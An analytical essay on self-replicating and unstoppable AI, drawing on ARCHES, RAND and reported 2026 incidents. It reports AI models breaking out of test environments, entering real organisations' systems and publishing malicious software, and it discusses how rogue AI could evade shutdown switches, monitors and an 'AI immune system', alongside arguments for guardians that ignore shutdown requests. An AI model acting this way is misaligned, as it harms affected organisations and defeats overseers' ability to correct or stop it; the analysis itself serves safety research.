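Critch and Krueger compare a self-copying AI to a virus that kills a large animal. The virus breaks down the animal's cells to get material for more viruses, and the animal dies as a side effect. The virus only has to overwhelm or evade the immune system, a narrow problem it can solve without being more intelligent than the animal in any ordinary sense.

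Humanity's equivalent of an immune system is everything people do to find and remove unwanted software and machines, from running security programs to cutting the power. An AI that could beat these defences might still be unable to hold a conversation or design a bridge.

Slammer, a computer worm from January 2003, shows that rapid copying takes little intelligence. The whole program was 376 bytes long, about the size of a short paragraph. It infected most of the roughly 75,000 vulnerable computers within ten minutes, before anyone could respond. It disrupted networks around the world, but it was nowhere near prepotent, because people could easily reverse the spread afterwards. Restarting a computer removed the worm, and an update that was already available kept it from coming back.

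Slammer also shows a weakness in the comparison, because a worm that never changes becomes harmless once people patch the flaw it exploits. To keep growing for months, a self-copying AI would have to get past defences that people were constantly improving. It could find new ways in, which would take broader ability than Critch and Krueger's example suggests. Or its copies could vary at random, as viruses do, so that some survived each new defence.

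### Growth and removal

Suppose a released system has 1,000 copies, and each day the number doubles before people remove 40% of them. The number is multiplied by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 each day, so it reaches about 237,000 after 30 days. If people remove 60% instead, the number is multiplied by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 each day, and only about one copy is left after 30 days.

If the copies multiply by *g* each day and people remove a fraction *r* of them, the number grows whenever *g*(1 − *r*) > 1. To shrink the number, people have to remove more than 1 − 1/*g* of the copies every day, which is more than half if the copies double and more than two-thirds if they triple. Whether the number grows depends on how quickly people respond as well as on the program's code.

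People might be able to remove only a fixed number of copies each day. Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 copies, the number doubles daily, and people can remove 10,000 a day. After six days there are 6,400 copies, and people who start removing them then will finish in two days. After seven days there are 12,800, and people who start then will never catch up. If the copies went on to transform the Earth, the program would become prepotent between the sixth day and the seventh, without any change to its code.

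A week may not be long enough to find out what is happening. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials advising the president during a global cyberattack. About a week of game time passed before they learned that the cause was uncontrolled AI agents, which were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure with no known motive. The exercise showed that officials would badly need to know who or what was behind such an attack. Its designers chose the length of the delay, so it is not an estimate of how long identification would take. But a week's delay could matter, because copies that doubled every day would multiply 128-fold in that time.

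Early success could also mislead people. Suppose that one copy in 1,000 has a variation that makes it impossible to find, and that its own copies inherit the variation. People remove 60% of the others each day. The total falls to about 326 after six days, then starts to rise. By the tenth day it is above 1,100, and about nine in ten copies are impossible to find.

### What the copies need from people

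Unlike a virus, which gets everything it needs from its host's cells, a self-copying AI would need computers, electricity, maintenance and probably money, all of which people still supply. A large AI model also needs specialised chips, most of which are in data centres. The owners charge for the chips' use and have good reason to investigate when someone uses them without paying.

The copies would eventually run out of computers. If there were a million suitable machines, 1,000 copies that doubled every day would fill them in about ten days. Further growth would then depend on building chip factories and power stations, which takes months or years and would give people much more time to respond.

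A program that filled every computer and then stopped growing would not necessarily transform the Earth. Critch and Krueger's description of replication speed addresses this by requiring the AI to consume the Earth's physical resources as well as copy itself. To do both, an AI would need mines, factories and power stations that ran without human workers, like the machine economy in the third case. It might still lack general intelligence, but it would need many more abilities than Slammer had.

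A self-copying AI might disable the power grids it depended on, much as a virus can kill its host. Many people could die before anyone restored electricity, water and food. However, the copies would stop running when the power failed, and survivors could rebuild with clean machines. A software-only outbreak therefore seems more likely to cause a terrible but recoverable disaster than to be prepotent. This would become less certain if people came to depend so heavily on computers that they could not rebuild without them.

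### What AI systems could do by late 2026

To spread on its own, an AI system would have to obtain computing power, install a working copy of itself, and keep that copy running while people tried to remove it. It could spread even if it often failed. If each attempt took four steps and the system succeeded at each step 80% of the time, it would complete about 41% of its attempts. That could be enough for rapid growth if attempts were quick and used few resources.

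Researchers have begun to test whether AI models can copy themselves. Stix and colleagues cite 2025 work by Black and others on autonomous replication, but decline to estimate how likely any specific ability is to lead to loss of control.

Several incidents in 2026 provide evidence about some of the steps, because they involved real networks. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

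Anthropic published a fuller assessment in September that added a fourth incident. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment let it reach the real internet.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. It then used information from one of those systems to enter a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped after identifying them as real. The four incidents took place over seven test runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours.

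Behaviour of this kind has also occurred without a wrong setting. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately allowed internet access when it tested Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended limits of the test in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

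These incidents show that AI models could work for many hours on real networks and break into some of the systems they found. They provide much less evidence about replication. Each of the four incidents Anthropic assessed in September involved a single instance of a model, and the software Mythos 5 distributed was not a copy of Mythos 5.

None of these events came close to prepotence. They affected a small number of organisations, and people could stop the models. In the four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between AI agents and no attempt to hide what the models had done.

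### Stopping an AI that has spread around the world

Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's work on human extinction, also looked at what people could do about an AI that was already running all over the world. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considered three extreme measures:

- an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the ground, which could damage electronics over a wide area;
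- a shutdown of the global internet;
- specialised "tool AI" that people would deploy against the rogue system.

According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the study found that none of the three was reliable or effective, and that all of them could cause catastrophic collateral damage.

Each of these measures might fail. An electromagnetic pulse could destroy the power grids people need while missing some of the computers that run the AI. Shutting down the internet would stop copies from spreading between networks but not from running on machines they had already reached. It would also deprive people of their main way to coordinate a response. Tool AI might do less damage, but it would have to find copies faster than they multiplied, and people would have to be able to trust it.

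However, these results do not show that a rogue AI would be prepotent. Vermeer chose measures that one country could in principle carry out quickly and alone, whereas the ARCHES test assumes that all of humanity cooperates. If everyone agreed, the staff of every data centre could disconnect the power, and people could stop making suitable chips and check each machine before restarting it. This would be enormously expensive and would probably kill some people. But as long as people still ran the data centres and power stations, a united humanity could probably stop an AI that existed only as software.

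### Why one company's off switch is not enough

Stopping an AI is much easier while it runs only on its developer's computers. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a central system that tracks its research jobs and can stop them. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

According to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Control Room checks whether a job still has permission to run each time the job requests more output from a model. It refuses the request if someone has ordered the job to stop, and it refuses all requests if Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it. The system briefly stores recent permissions, which causes the delay of up to 35 seconds that OpenAI is trying to eliminate. Control Room covers all research on OpenAI's most advanced models, while the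 company's public services have separate emergency arrangements.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes other safeguards, including isolated research environments, monitoring of models that staff use, and protections for released models. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, and that the training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway.

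The 35 seconds begin only when a person decides to stop a job or an automatic monitor triggers the stop, and the shutdown can also fail. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes an incident two months earlier in which OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

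Copies that doubled once a day would increase by only about 8% in that time. A program as fast as the Slammer worm, which at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds, could multiply 17-fold in 35 seconds. So even a very quick shutdown might be too slow to stop a small program that had already begun to spread. Large AI models could not copy themselves nearly as fast.

Control Room works because OpenAI runs the computers and every job needs permission to run. A copy on someone else's computer could run without that permission. OpenAI might not know it existed, and could not legally or technically switch it off. Removing every copy would be difficult even if everybody wanted the AI stopped. Suppose 100 organisations hold copies and each has a 99% chance of finding and deleting all of its own. If these chances are independent, there is only about a 37% chance that they will all succeed. If they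 miss one copy and the number then doubles every day, there will be more than a million after 20 days.

Critch and Krueger suggest that when several groups share a system, it may sometimes make sense to let any one of them order a shutdown. That would help with a single system but not with separate copies, because each group could stop only its own copy.

Critch and Krueger therefore also recommend precautions before release. If others could modify an AI or scale it up until it threatened public safety, its developers should probably disguise its code to make this harder. When many people work on a system that is nearly prepotent, they may need a way to run experiments without seeing all of the code. Critch and Krueger also want close monitoring of, and often limits on, access to hardware powerful enough to reverse-engineer such a system. But secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to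 discover that a system is dangerous.

### How developers could miss the danger

A self-copying system could easily lead to unrecognised prepotence, one of the five types of deployment in the ARCHES classification. Suppose a company releases a program that copies itself between servers to keep a service running. The copies double each day, but people can remove 60% of them daily, so any outbreak will die out. A few years later, computers are cheaper and the copies triple each day. The number of copies is now multiplied by 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 each day, so people can no longer contain an outbreak. To notice the danger, the company would have to track how many computers the program could reach and how fast people could remove it, because the code itself has not changed.

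In the other form of unrecognised prepotence, the system is already prepotent when its developers release it. They might have tested it on a closed network of 50 computers, where it soon ran out of space, and concluded that it spread slowly. An AI with more social and planning ability could also learn to "work around" the measures people use to prevent the release of prepotent systems, because doing so helps it achieve its assigned objective. Critch and Krueger conclude that developers need a rigorous theory for recognising prepotence, including in systems that hide what they can do.

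Anthropic's September account does not describe a prepotent system, but it is good evidence that developers can misjudge a system's reach. The company believed the models had no internet access. Its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment this severe, and they had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and could not be solved within the permitted limits.

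Anthropic also took until August 2026 to discover the fourth incident, which had happened in January, because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed some tests with internet access. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review 9.2 million of them, but found no other case as serious. People would probably notice a spreading system sooner, since it would leave traces on many people's computers, but even a few weeks' delay could be decisive if the number of copies doubled every day.

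Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models wrote that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and added clearer signs that the systems were real. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. One type of monitor that Anthropic tested afterwards would have missed the incident because it accepted the model's written claim that nothing was real, but other monitors would have caught it.

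In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how far these results apply outside a simulation.

Stix and colleagues propose paying more attention to a system's circumstances, because researchers still understand poorly how its abilities and tendencies contribute to loss of control. They recommend reviewing where an organisation will use the system, what resources the system can reach and what it has permission to do. In the Anthropic incidents, this review would have been useful only if the reviewers had tested the internet connection themselves, because the models were supposed to have no internet access.

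Stix and colleagues also warn that society may reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and ability to cause loss of control if something triggers it. An ordinary malfunction could be enough, even without misalignment, such as a mistake in the rule that limits how many copies a program makes. They therefore recommend wide-reaching emergency plans that are easy to carry out.

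### Criteria for who could build prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger propose research into what a group would need in order to develop a prepotent system. Governments could then require groups with that capacity to register and accept outside audits. Many people would want oversight to begin well before this point, but Critch and Krueger think it should be easy to agree that the capacity to build prepotent AI is enough to justify it. The research would help people to separate four kinds of computing work:

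- work that is obviously safe;
- work that requires developers to take their own precautions;
- work that requires oversight by an outside regulator;
- work that nobody should do, such as developing a misaligned prepotent system.

Other regulations already use thresholds in this way. Some American farming rules apply only above a certain level of production, land area or fuel storage. AI rules might similarly apply only above a certain level of data, communication bandwidth or processing power.

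A resource can be necessary for building prepotent AI without being sufficient. If building it required at least 10,000 advanced chips, regulators could safely ignore groups with fewer, but most groups with more might still be harmless. If 10 million chips were sufficient, every group with that many would need oversight. For groups between the two figures, regulators would have to look at other evidence, such as what each group was trying to build.

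Nobody can safely build many prepotent systems to see what they require, so Critch and Krueger suggest starting with games, where researchers can measure how much extra speed or memory a program needs to beat people or other programs. They also mention generative adversarial networks, in which one AI system produces imitations and another learns to detect them. Developers often have to slow one system down so that it does not get too far ahead. Results like these might eventually lead to a theory that predicts which of two systems will dominate without anyone running the contest. The theory might also predict when an AI would learn too quickly for society to adapt.

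Such a theory could be useful before prepotent AI is possible. For example, two groups of people might agree, perhaps by treaty, that neither would develop technology that was "relatively prepotent" towards the other. Relative prepotence is close to the adapted definition in the second case.

The research could also do harm. Experiments in which AI systems compete to dominate people or each other might select for systems that are good at it. Publishing thresholds would show malicious groups what to acquire, and might encourage other groups to operate just below the limit, as drivers tend to drive at the speed limit. Critch and Krueger advise sharing the results with discretion and setting limits on the assumption that many groups will come very close to them.

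Self-copying systems are a particular problem for thresholds based on a developer's resources. A small group could release a program that then obtained most of its computing power from other people's machines. An audit of the group's own computers might find nothing unusual. Regulators would also need to ask whether a system could copy itself and how quickly people could remove it. They could measure the speed of removal by putting harmless test programs on networks whose owners had agreed to it and timing how long the staff took to find every copy.

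## Sixth case: a protective AI that cannot be switched off

Audits and limits on computing power depend on people to keep dangerous AI out of use. An alternative is to build an AI that does this itself and that nobody can switch off, so that no government, criminal or rival AI can remove the protection. Such an AI might be prepotent by design.

### A prepotent AI that people survive

Suppose a group of countries builds a protective AI to prevent anyone from deploying AI that humans could not survive. It takes over the world's chip factories, power grids and data centres, moves much of industry to sites it can monitor, and defends them all. People live longer and more comfortably than before. They can ask for cheaper medicine or a new park, and the AI usually agrees, but it ignores every request to shut down.

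If this reorganisation of the world is large enough, the guardian is prepotent, because people can redirect the transformation but not end it. It is not a misaligned prepotent AI (MPAI) as long as the human species can survive. Critch and Krueger accept that an AI can be prepotent without being an MPAI, and they consider whether, with enough research, humanity might "eventually relinquish control of the Earth" to such an AI and stay alive.

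Bostrom would call the guardian a sovereign, an AI with an open-ended mandate to act in the world. It is aligned with people but not under their control. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the physicist Anthony Aguirre illustrated the difference with a chief executive whose employees disagree with the boss about everything but still do as they are told. The boss controls those employees, but they are not aligned with the boss. Aguirre believes that nobody will be able to control a true superintelligence, because the gap in ability will be too large. If he is right, people could only choose whether to build a superintelligent guardian, since they would have no way to keep an off switch once it existed.

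### Critch's case against building one

Critch and Krueger write that developing any of the abilities that might make an AI prepotent would carry a "considerable and highly objectionable risk", because humanity could lose control of the future. They ask why anyone would not instead build highly beneficial AI that people can stop.

Critch was more direct in the 2020 interview for the Future of Life Institute's podcast, taking human fragility as a reason not to make prepotent AI at all. In a passage quoted in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, Critch warned that if people "lose control of the knobs", meaning the conditions they need to stay alive, someone or something may set those conditions wrongly. Critch also considered an uncontrollable AI built to protect humanity, but disliked the idea because a misaligned one would certainly kill everyone.

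"Certainly" is too strong, because humanity would survive some of the guardian's mistakes, such as wrongly banning motorcycles. The stronger point is that people could not correct any of its mistakes, including the fatal ones.

Some of those mistakes would be hard to avoid because people do not yet know the right answer. For example, ARCHES can leave aside whether digital copies of people count as human, but an unstoppable protective AI would need a working answer. It might forever forbid people to become digital if it protected only biological humans, or let the last biological humans die out if it counted the copies as human.

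Critch and Krueger's question about beneficial AI is easy to answer for medicine or clean energy, where being impossible to stop does not make an AI more useful. It is harder to answer for protection, because some people may want to remove that protection.

### Whether an off switch does more good than harm

An early reader of ARCHES asked for an argument that prepotent AI is more dangerous than AI people can stop, and suspected that the opposite might be true. The reader thought a prepotent AI would be harder to turn into a weapon and harder to train on a single crude objective, and that people would be less tempted to use it rashly because they could see the results would be irrevocable. The reader expected that humans under a well-aligned AI would live rather like house cats, happy and with as much say as they wanted.

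The point about weapons is partly right. Once the guardian is running, a dictator who seizes its headquarters cannot give it new orders. But whoever chose its goals beforehand could already have misused it, and a prepotent AI with a military goal would be a weapon that even its makers could not recall. An obviously irreversible result does not always deter people, particularly if they expect a rival to act first. As for the cats, their owners decide whether they may breed, and a cat whose owner loses interest can do nothing about it.

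Whether an off switch makes humanity safer depends on how likely people are to use it to fix a fatal flaw and how likely someone is to misuse it. Suppose a protective AI has a 10% chance of a fatal flaw. If nobody can stop it, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving. Now suppose people can stop it and would find and fix 70% of fatal flaws in time, which reduces the risk from flaws to 3%, but there is a 5% chance that someone would misuse the switch and let a lethal AI loose. The chance of survival is then 0.97 × 0.95, or about 92%, so the switch is worth having. If the chance of misuse is 10%, survival falls to about 87% and the switch does more harm than good. The two designs are equally safe when the chance of misuse is about 7%.

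In this model, the unstoppable design compares better over longer periods. If the risk of misuse is 0.1% a year, the cumulative risk passes 7% after about 75 years, whereas people might find most of the flaws they will ever find in the first decade. Keeping the switch for a trial period and then destroying it would limit the risk of misuse while giving people time to find flaws, but a guardian with hidden aims would have good reason to behave well until the switch was gone.

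### Pivotal acts and pivotal processes

The most forceful defence of using AI in this way comes from a debate about pivotal acts, single large actions that would move humanity off a dangerous path. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who thinks that advanced AI will kill everyone by default, made the case in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He argued that soon after one group learns to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), others will too, and one of them will destroy the world unless somebody prevents it. His deliberately blunt example of prevention is an AGI that burns all the world's GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs. He also argued that there are no weak pivotal acts, because any AI able to stop every other AGI project would be powerful enough to be dangerous itself.

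Yudkowsky would accept an AGI that carried out such a task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not think current techniques are on course to produce even that.

Critch agrees that an AI with so much power would be unsafe, and concludes that no single group should plan to use one. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) describes what would happen if a company intended to burn everyone else's chips. Its frightened competitors would race to act first. The company would also need employees willing to violate other people's property and national borders, and its chief executive would have to wonder whether one of those employees might leave with a copy of the AI and use it against the company.

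Critch recommends a pivotal process instead, in which many institutions each make part of the change. The example is an "AI immune system", which would combine a much more secure internet with a network of devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse to disable any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. One company might design the devices, and various countries might build and install them. Critch thinks trying this would be safer and more practical than relying on one group, but does not predict that humanity will manage this much coordination.

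Yudkowsky replied that the immune system sounded less frightening than burning GPUs mainly because it was vaguer. Someone would have to monitor every computer in the world and deal with countries that refused. Another commenter asked what would happen if a system in the United States detected a rogue AI in China, perhaps mistakenly, and fired.

Some people also doubted that it would work. There would be too much monitoring for people to do, so computers would have to do it, and a program complex enough to recognise rogue AI might be complex enough to hack. The rogue AI could suppress the alarm, move to shielded machines, or forge a signal that the pulse had already gone off. A commenter who knew about hardware attacks in detail replied that engineers can make some systems extremely hard to hack, for instance by having three separate computers vote on every result and never letting them run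 outside code. These methods suit a satellite better than a monitor that needs constant updates to recognise new kinds of AI.

A defender of pivotal acts commented on Critch's post that "safer" can mean two things. A safer policy may be one that is less likely to cause a disaster itself, or one that makes a disaster from any cause less likely. The example was the American restrictions on COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, which reduced the harm that bad tests could do but led to much more harm from the disease. Similarly, a careful AI company that refuses to act will not itself destroy the world, but a careless competitor may do so a year later. The defender also suggested a gentler pivotal act, in which an AGI helps create fast digital emulations of the best human thinkers, and the emulations watch other AI projects and intervene early.

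Another commenter objected that searching for one decisive action leads people to overlook many small changes that could together be enough. This commenter put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at about 2–5%. The defender thought such an act was probably necessary.

The distinction between the two meanings of "safer" is the best reply to Critch's warning about misalignment. A guardian with a 10% chance of killing everyone is worth building if the alternative is a 50% chance. However, this is an argument for acting decisively, which an AI can do without being unstoppable. An AI that burned every GPU once and then shut down would not be prepotent, because people could build new chip factories within several years. Those years might be enough to make a better plan. Only an AI that kept burning chips forever would permanently take the decision away from humanity.

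Sharing the work doesn't guarantee that people can stop the result, either. Fifty countries could jointly build a protective AI that they couldn't shut down even together, and one company could build one that any government could shut down. Critch's two posts on pivotal acts are mostly about who should act, while prepotence is defined by what people can still do afterwards.

### Whether an enforced ban would be prepotent

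If the same reader is right that a worldwide ban on prepotent AI would itself be prepotent, perhaps nobody can coherently aim to avoid prepotence. The reader expected humanity to eventually need AI to maintain binding treaties, because nothing else would solve the last coordination problems.

An ordinary treaty with human inspectors is not prepotent, even if the inspectors use AI to search for hidden data centres, as long as the AI stops when governments tell it to. An AI that kept enforcing the ban after every country had repealed it would be prepotent only if it also transformed the Earth on the scale the definition requires.

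A ban that people can repeal forbids prepotent AI only for now and does not make it impossible. But the ban can be useful without restraining a united humanity, because the usual danger is that one company or country will go ahead against everyone else's wishes. If repeal required the consent of 150 countries, no small group could release itself from the treaty, yet humanity could still change its mind.

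Leaving people in charge is risky because they may make a bad decision or let the treaty collapse. If the chance of this were 5% per century, the treaty would have only about a 60% chance of lasting ten centuries. An unstoppable enforcer might keep the treaty in place for longer, but it would also keep any errors in the rules in place for longer.

### A guardian that changes almost nothing

A guardian AI might also restrict people very little. It could block any attempt to train or run a system above a certain level of ability and otherwise leave the world alone. Farms, cities and elections would continue as before, but nobody could ever remove the guardian.

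This AI is unstoppable, but it probably does not meet the first condition for prepotence. Ten years after its deployment, the Earth would look much the same from space as it did the day before deployment.

That conclusion depends on comparing the Earth before and after the AI is deployed. If rival AI systems would otherwise have covered the planet with factories, the world with the guardian differs enormously from the world without it. But if we compare those two worlds, whether an AI is prepotent depends on what its rivals would have done, and an AI that prevented a single nuclear launch might count as transforming the Earth. The ARCHES wording, in which deployment would "transform the state of humanity's habitat", fits the before-and-after comparison better.

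People would still have lost an important choice, because they could never build more advanced AI, even after learning how to do it safely. If the guardian mistook a cancer researcher's computer for a threat, no one could overrule it. And if humanity needed more advanced AI to reach technological maturity, the guardian would cause permanent stagnation. That would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, even though the guardian is neither prepotent nor unsurvivable.

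The idea of a decisive strategic advantage is more likely to apply to this case, because an AI that could defeat every rival system and resist all of humanity could probably dominate the world if it tried. But the guardian might have much narrower powers. Suppose it can only disable chips, and it controls the only factories that can make them. It could not conquer anyone, so it would not have a decisive strategic advantage either. Neither concept would then cover humanity's permanent loss of control over one of its most important technologies.

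A guardian might not be able to stay so unobtrusive. If training a dangerous AI takes 100,000 chips at first, and better methods halve that number every year, it will take about 100 chips after ten years and only one after 17. A guardian that began by watching a few hundred data centres would end up watching every office and bedroom with a computer, unless it also suppressed research into better methods. Its makers might have meant it to change the world very little, but they could not stop it from expanding to keep up. It might become prepotent decades after its deployment without any change in its purpose.

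### Existential safety systems

ARCHES aims to develop existential safety systems, whose primary purpose would be to keep humanity in existence, as one of its objectives for technology that many groups oversee together. Critch and Krueger also observe that safe AI could automate preventive measures against other catastrophes. An existential safety system need not be prepotent. For example, a network that watched for new pandemics could be built primarily to keep humanity in existence and still be easy to unplug.

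Critch and Krueger think that shared oversight would make such systems more likely. A committee from several institutions can pool its members' knowledge, and it will tend to give weight to goals they all share, most clearly survival. They warn that committees are also prone to groupthink and collusion against outsiders. Collusion would be a particular worry with a global guardian, because its overseers could become something like the ten-member council.

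It is less clear whether an existential safety system must be stoppable to be acceptable. Humanity could survive indefinitely under an unstoppable system that worked. But Critch and Krueger say that people may need to keep "safe and legitimate means" of shutting systems down if AI ever approaches prepotence. They also say that an AI that provably benefited all of humanity should preserve humanity's *ability* to avoid extinction. An unstoppable system might prevent extinction without preserving that ability.

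Requiring several people to agree before a guardian AI is shut down can make its off switch hard to misuse, which weakens much of the case for making the guardian unstoppable. Suppose seven people hold keys and each has a 5% chance of being corrupt. If any one of them can shut the guardian down, there is a 30% chance that at least one person with that power is corrupt. If four must agree, the chance that at least four are corrupt is about 0.02%. The switch would still be dependable in an emergency. If all seven are honest and each has a 90% chance of being reachable, at least four will be available 99.7% of the time. These figures assume that the risks are independent, which they would not be if a hostile AI could bribe or threaten all seven. Even so, a guardian can be very hard for a minority of key-holders to disable without being prepotent, because a majority could still shut it down.

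Another way to prevent misuse is to make the guardian's loyalties harder to redirect. Critch and Krueger suggest that an AI could derive its loyalties from the whole history of the people and institutions that created it, instead of from a setting that names whom to serve. Someone who stole the system could not then change its loyalties by editing one line. This would protect against some of the misuse that worried the reader without making the guardian impossible to stop.

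Shutting a guardian down could also be dangerous. Critch and Krueger point out that a hospital can manage when one doctor takes a day off sick, but not when all of them do. A partial shutdown may be worse than a complete one. For example, if air traffic controllers stopped work, it would be more dangerous for pilots to keep taking off than to stop too. If the guardian's monitors stopped but its weapons did not, the weapons might fire based on old information. People would therefore need a rehearsed way to hand each of the guardian's jobs to a human team or a backup system.

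The guardian would also have to accept the shutdown order. One idea in ARCHES is to keep an AI unsure whether it is in a test or in the real world. It may then obey a shutdown command, because refusing in a test would mean that its developers never deploy it. But an AI that thinks about this question may learn to recognise tests and behave well only in them. Anthropic's incidents in 2026 suggest that an AI may also be too ready to believe that nothing is real.

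The remaining reason to build a guardian that even a united humanity could not stop is that a hostile AI might persuade everyone to switch the guardian off. Requiring people to ask for a full year before the guardian stands down would give them time to reconsider, though a patient hostile AI could keep deceiving them for that long. But if people are that easy to deceive, they might also be deceived when they write the guardian's instructions, and nobody could correct those instructions afterward.
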